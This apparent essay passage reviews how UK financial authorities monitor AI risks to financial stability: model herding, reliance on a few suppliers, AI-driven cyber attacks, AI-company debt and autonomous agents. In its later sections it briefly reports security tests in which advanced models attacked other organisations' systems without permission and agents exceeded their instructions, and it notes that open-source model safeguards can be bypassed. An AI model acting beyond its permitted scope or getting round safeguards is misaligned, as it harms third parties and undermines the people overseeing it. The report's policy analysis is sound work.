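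For lending, the most useful evidence would show which firms share a model, component or data set. The number of lenders that use AI for underwriting is a poor guide to this. Supervisors may know what each bank uses, but someone has to combine what they know, and a free component may not appear on any list of suppliers.

The committee also listed sources it might add, depending on how the risks developed:

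- an adapted AI Survey
- reports of incidents involving AI
- more structured questioning of market participants
- thematic reviews, in which supervisors examine one use of AI, such as lending, across firms
- system-wide exercises to explore AI-related risks
- stress tests of operational resilience against attacks that use AI.

Thematic reviews seem most likely to uncover the problem in the lending example before it causes losses, because supervisors could compare the ten lenders' models directly. Incident reports would help only after something had gone wrong, though the FPC also wanted to learn about near misses. The Bank could study herding by asking many firms how their trading models would respond to the same shock. It has already run one system-wide exercise on how indebted firms might all sell at once.

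The table gives no numerical thresholds for action, such as the market share that would make a supplier too dominant or the number of banks that could safely use one model. The committee hoped that monitoring would help it work out what further protections might be needed and "at what point they may become appropriate".

The FPC also used its judgement when it set the countercyclical capital buffer that April, but it could compare household debt, company debt and credit growth with their long-run averages. Most of the AI measures in the table have no comparable history, so even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret.

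### Why market data may not show AI

AI is difficult to observe because firms use it as one input among many. The FPC warned that AI's effects may not be immediately apparent in the market data and measures of firms' resilience that the committee normally relies on. If ten funds sell government bonds on the same afternoon, the data will show the sales but not whether the funds used similar models, reacted to the same news or had to repay the same lender.

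The Bank can use its data on hedge funds to spot a large, concentrated risk building up, whatever led the funds to borrow. According to the minutes of the April 2025 meetings, hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds had risen from £4 billion at the start of 2024 to £61 billion in March 2025, and a small number of funds accounted for much of it. But the FPC said that authorities found it hard to monitor such risks comprehensively because they lacked timely data covering everyone in the market. It would be even harder to work out which trades AI had influenced.

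Authorities in other countries face the same difficulty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), found that most respondents collected data on AI adoption but few collected any on AI-related market correlations.

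The Board distinguished direct indicators, which measure a weakness itself, from proxies, which give only indirect evidence of it. A direct indicator of reliance on suppliers could be the number of critical AI services that depend on a single company. Authorities could also estimate how long firms would need to switch to another supplier, though the Board found little evidence that authorities were studying this in depth. It described the Bank and FCA's surveys as among the richest public sources of information about reliance on AI suppliers.

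For market correlations, the Board found no direct indicators available, such as a measure of how AI models interact or the results of stress tests. It suggested three proxies instead: how many institutions use each popular model or data source, how much autonomy AI has in important markets, and whether prices become more volatile or move together more as AI use grows.

Each of these proxies could mislead. Funds can use the same model for different purposes, or make the same trade using different models. A statistical link between AI use and volatility might exist because AI causes volatility, because firms adopt AI to cope with volatile markets, or for some other reason. The Board mentioned a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that trading volumes, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices were associated with outages of ChatGPT. Outages are useful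 for research because traders don't choose when they happen. The finding suggests that some investors were relying on ChatGPT, but does not establish that ChatGPT made them trade alike.

Proxies for adoption have problems too. Patent applications, for example, don't capture the AI systems that banks buy from others. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks levelled off over the three years before the Board's report, but a US government business survey found that lenders' use of AI had risen sharply in 2025.

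The Board reported little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations were affecting markets. That is only mildly reassuring, because authorities lack good ways of detecting them. Authorities would also be slow to spot them, since fewer than half of those in the Board's survey collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often.

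## Is monitoring enough?

In January 2026 the MPs on Parliament's Treasury Committee decided that monitoring was not enough. After an inquiry of almost a year, they accused the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. According to *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, the MPs thought the regulators were not "doing enough" and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm. Their chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said she did not feel confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, as Financial Planning Today's *Financial overseers' approach to AI risks 'serious harm'* reported.

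The MPs made two main demands on financial stability. They wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be better prepared for market shocks that AI might cause. They also wanted HM Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. If HM Treasury was slow, they said, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) should use its power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

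All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label and said that existing rules already covered AI, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). Parliament published their replies on 16 April 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). In the Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), dated 1 April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that the Bank was monitoring AI closely and would "not hesitate to act when justified".

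An MP had pressed Benjamin on urgency in January 2024. He did not sign that letter, and he was not a witness when the MPs questioned the Bank in October 2025.

### What the Bank was doing

At the October hearing, Hillier asked the officials whether they knew what they were looking for. "Or are you waiting for something to go wrong before you act?" she added. Jonathan Hall, the external FPC member, told the Treasury Committee that the FPC was looking for risks to important institutions, markets and services, and that for now the dangers from AI were "hypothetical future worlds". The FPC did not think the AI already adopted by firms posed a systemic risk, so it had made no recommendations. If the risk grew, he expected firms and their supervisors to respond first.

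Breeden's letter shows that the Bank had done more than wait. In 2023 the PRA issued principles for managing the risks of banks' models, which took AI into account, and it made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. The industry and government taskforce on AI had published two cyber attack scenarios, guidance for firms, and a model for dividing security responsibilities between AI suppliers and their customers. But nearly all the work described in the letter was research, discussion or guidance, and none of it was a new binding rule on AI. At the hearing, David Geale of the FCA could not recall regulators intervening over a firm's management of AI in particular, though the FCA had once taken action against a lender that did not understand its own algorithm.

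The FPC reached the same conclusion as Hall. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The FPC asked the Bank and FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. For trading, however, the FPC based its reassurance on data that cannot reliably detect herding.

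The resilience of the financial system is a better defence of the Bank than its long list of projects. Hall told MPs that the FPC tries to make the system resilient so that a shock does not become a disaster, and much of that resilience works whatever causes the shock. When war in the Middle East unsettled markets in early 2026, some hedge funds unwound positions they held in common. As a group, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%. Their sales amplified the moves in bond prices, but the market kept working. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), the FPC said this was partly because money market funds, and the funds that pension schemes use to match their liabilities, had become more resilient in recent years.

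A bond market that can absorb a wave of selling can do so whether people or programs place the orders. The FPC therefore has good reason not to wait for proof that AI causes herding, and not to assume that it needs a special rule for AI. This reasoning holds only if AI does not make the selling much larger or faster than the authorities have planned for, and a stress test is one way to check.

### Stress tests

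Hall agreed with the MPs that an AI scenario could be valuable. He said the Bank's first system-wide exercise had not involved AI but that a future one could. In such an exercise, firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn how others have responded, and then respond again. This can expose a plan that makes sense for one firm but fails when everyone adopts it, such as selling bonds to a fund that is itself trying to sell.

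Hall also suggested a test for individual models, drawing on the 2008 crisis. Banks had bundled American mortgages into securities that earned high credit ratings because risk models assumed that few borrowers would get into trouble at the same time. The correlation then rose sharply, and the worst losses fell on institutions that had not realised how much depended on that assumption. An AI model could contain a similar weakness that hardly matters in normal markets. Hall proposed using AI to search for the conditions in which a model fails, which differs from checking that it can cope with a shock somebody has already imagined.

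In the April letter, Breeden agreed that stress testing and scenario analysis were valuable. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios of how AI investment, development and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, and planned to draw on them in its wider stress testing. The Bank was also working to include AI in cyber and operational tests, and was working with international partners on simulations to study when AI trading agents might herd.

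The MPs had asked for a test to make firms readier for a market shock caused by AI, and this was not quite that. The scenario analysis is for the Bank's own use, and the simulations use artificial agents in an artificial market, so neither requires a bank or hedge fund to show what its own systems would do. The cyber tests involve real firms but address a different danger. Breeden accepted the principle but did not promise the test or give a date for one.

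The Bank has not published results from an AI-specific stress test, and Breeden gave no results from the simulations. In June 2026 she said the Bank was still "experimenting" with them in Project Logos, whose partners include Germany's Bundesbank. The simulations are meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The researchers could also explore whether changing the agents' objectives, or stopping trading across the market, would reduce the damage.

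The Bank's second system-wide exercise, under way in 2026, is about private markets. This choice is defensible because several borrowers with links to private credit had recently defaulted, while Hall had described the dangers of AI trading as hypothetical. But it leaves firms' responses to an AI-driven market shock untested.

### Critical third parties

HM Treasury decides which suppliers become critical third parties. The Bank and the FCA can give it information but can't designate a company themselves. A supplier can qualify if its failure could damage the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designation lets the regulators investigate a company that is not a financial firm and enforce their rules against it. The Bank, PRA and FCA published those rules in November 2024.

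Tom Mutton, a Bank director, told the MPs that the Bank had paid close attention to the problem since 2017, beginning with cloud computing. The FPC concluded in 2021 that the problem was material for financial stability and asked for the new powers, which have been in place since 2024. Mutton said AI models were hard to separate from cloud and data services because suppliers tended to sell them as a package. Designating a large cloud company might therefore bring much of the AI that banks use under direct oversight, but a small specialist supplier would need its own designation.

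HM Treasury had not designated anyone when Breeden wrote to the MPs. It told them it was gathering evidence for possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Three months later, the FPC was still stressing the importance of "operationalising" the regime.

The MPs have a strong case for designation because it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026) reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 knocked several companies offline, including Lloyds Banking Group. Geale told the hearing that third parties had caused about 38% of recent outages. Leaving the matter to individual firms isn't enough because, as Hall pointed out, they often choose what is best for themselves rather than for the system.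 A bank may sensibly pay for a backup supplier without knowing that all its competitors plan to move to the same one on the same day.

However, most of the responsibility for the delay lies with HM Treasury. The Bank is partly responsible because the FPC could have formally recommended faster action, as the MPs suggested, but Breeden promised only that it would continue to monitor the regime. HM Treasury's first response to the MPs' report was to appoint two "AI Champions", from Starling Bank and Lloyds, to help firms adopt AI safely. The champions may be useful to firms, but they don't give regulators any power over a supplier.

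Designation would not stop outages or make banks less dependent on the same few companies. According to the trade body UK Finance, the Bank also expects important technology suppliers that are not designated to be resilient.

### Cyber attacks

On cyber risk, the authorities moved furthest from monitoring to action. At the October 2025 hearing, Jessica Rusu of the FCA said that AI was making attacks faster, more numerous and more sophisticated, but she described the improvements in security software as incremental and not "a massive step change". On 15 May 2026 the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury jointly described the most advanced models as a step change in capability, with significant implications for cyber security. Rusu was talking about defensive software, so the statements don't directly contradict each other, but the authorities had clearly become much more worried.

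In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) admitted, "We were surprised this Spring," after major advances in models that can find weaknesses in software. She called the cyber capabilities of AI agents her most immediate concern for financial stability.

In the May statement, the authorities told firms to take active steps so they could prevent, detect, contain and respond to faster attacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). In July the FPC said that rapid progress in AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability, and urged firms to act on the statement. The Bank and PRA were preparing to consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. UK Finance reports that the Bank was also considering AI scenarios for CBEST and STAR-FS, two schemes in which specialists run controlled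 attacks on a firm's systems. The Bank wanted these scenarios to cover disruption at many firms at once, with less time to respond.

The Bank can use this episode to argue that it saw a change and responded within months, using rules broad enough to cover it. But the MPs can also use it to argue that the Bank's monitoring had not prepared it for the change, and that its first response was to tell firms to do better under existing rules.

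Breeden said that open-source models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people could get past their safeguards. Criminals could therefore have a dangerous capability less than a year after a leading laboratory first demonstrates it. The authorities can issue a public warning in that time, but they probably can't consult on a rule, finalise it and give firms time to comply. Even fixing known weaknesses is difficult, because attackers can study a software update to learn what it repairs, while a rushed update can cause an outage.

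Breeden asked whether firms might need better ways to recover, but did not propose requiring them. One possibility she raised was for one bank to take over another's basic functions during an attack, as Ukraine has planned for since 2022. She also asked whether important firms might have to keep a completely separate backup, or be able to rebuild their main systems from scratch.

In the autumn, Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, told finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (2026) reported that Bailey's letter followed security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models had targeted other organisations' systems without permission. The FPC's next meeting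 was due on 25 September, according to the Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record July 2026* (2026). On 30 September, the Bank said that AI's ability to act autonomously was adding to financial risks and that incidents during AI testing had made it more important for firms to prepare, according to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026).

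### AI companies' shares and debts

Hall told the MPs in October 2025 that people spent a lot of time on hypothetical long-term risks from the use of AI, while the "imminent potential risk" came from the share prices of AI companies. Investors were counting on the companies' revenues to keep growing fast, and many had concentrated their money in the same shares. If optimism faded, they could lose money together.

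By July 2026 the FPC thought those prices were more stretched on some measures, and hedge funds were borrowing much more to invest in shares. AI companies were also taking on more debt. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated in November that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The FPC's November report called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a company that spends the money on its chips, so that the chip maker loses both an investment and a customer if the company fails.

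These problems could reach Britain if, for example, investors who lose money on American shares sell UK government bonds to raise cash, or lenders become less willing to finance British companies. Bailey also warned on 9 November that AI investment could threaten stability if returns disappointed or public trust weakened, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The FPC found in November that the UK financial system had so far been resilient, although investors had repeatedly changed their minds about AI companies' future earnings, adding to volatility.

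The criticism that the FPC is only watching is weaker for American share prices, because it has no power over them. The FPC can warn investors, press firms to understand their exposures and make sure banks can absorb losses. It could have asked banks to hold more capital, but in July it judged their existing capital adequate and left the countercyclical buffer unchanged.

### Agents that act without approval

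The April letter presented the existing rules as flexible and noted that industry welcomed them, though Breeden also said that the Bank was keeping its approach under review. She was more doubtful in her June speech, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent did was unlikely to be realistic. She thought more sophisticated ways of governing agents and holding people accountable for them might be needed.

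Someone who takes 30 seconds to check an action can approve 960 in an eight-hour day. If an agent proposes that many in a minute, the firm has to slow the agent down, let it act without individual approval, or have people approve actions they haven't really checked. The last may be the worst, because the safeguard would appear to work when it didn't.

Firms could instead set limits on an agent in advance and stop it when it exceeds them, but a limit on each agent does not control what many agents do together. Breeden said the question was therefore no longer only whether firms could use their models well, but also whether the system could observe and contain the resulting behaviour. She raised the possibility of a kill switch for markets that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a crash. For payments, the authorities would have to settle how a customer authorises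 an agent to make many purchases, and who pays when it makes a mistake.

Breeden made this argument before such agents were common in trading. She said firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, which is consistent with the AI Survey published that October. In November the FPC said recent incidents had shown how hard it was to control individual agents and groups of agents. Business Quarter reports that the FPC also examined how agents at different institutions could affect markets by interacting or reacting to similar information. The incidents Martin described happened in security tests, so they are evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that trading agents herd.

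The Bank therefore now treats agents as a subject for further work, where before it treated them as a subject to monitor, and a senior official has publicly questioned whether the existing rules will be enough. The Bank has not yet proposed a new rule for agents.

### The cost of acting too early or too late

Rusu gave the MPs an example of the danger of acting early. Regulators could have judged AI too risky for lending decisions and banned its use there. The FCA had since seen many cases in which customers got better outcomes because lenders used AI. A ban would have denied people those benefits, and Parliament might have taken years to reverse it.

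Waiting for evidence before acting risks letting the harm happen first. Chris Coghlan, an MP who had audited complex mortgage products at an investment bank in 2007, told the witnesses that he felt "a slight sense of déjà vu". He said he had not understood the models then and was pretty sure that almost nobody at the bank had either.

How likely a crisis must be to justify acting depends on the measure. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI-related crisis would cost the UK £10 billion. If restricting lending models would prevent the crisis but cost £2 billion in lost benefits, the restriction is worthwhile when the chance of the crisis is above 20%. If the restriction would prevent only half the damage because regulators understand the technology poorly, the chance must be above 40%. A stress test might cost £20 million and have only a one-in-ten chance of leading firms to make a repair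 that prevents the crisis. The test is worthwhile if the chance of the crisis is above 2%.

Rusu's argument therefore works well against detailed rules on how firms may use AI, but neither of the MPs' two main demands was for such rules. A stress test would commit the authorities to very little and give them evidence they lack. It is a more active form of monitoring, and the FPC had listed similar exercises among its possible sources of information in April 2025. Designation is a bigger step, with costs for the suppliers, but there is already strong evidence that banks depend on a few of them.

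Waiting is most useful when it brings better evidence. It did for cyber risk, because researchers could test new models and report the models' capabilities. On herding, the FPC could wait for years and learn little from market data, because the data don't show which trades AI influenced. Hall said the variety of models in the market was "quite hard for us to monitor". The FPC has set no numerical trigger for action on any of its four risk areas, so MPs have no agreed standard for judging whether it is acting too late.
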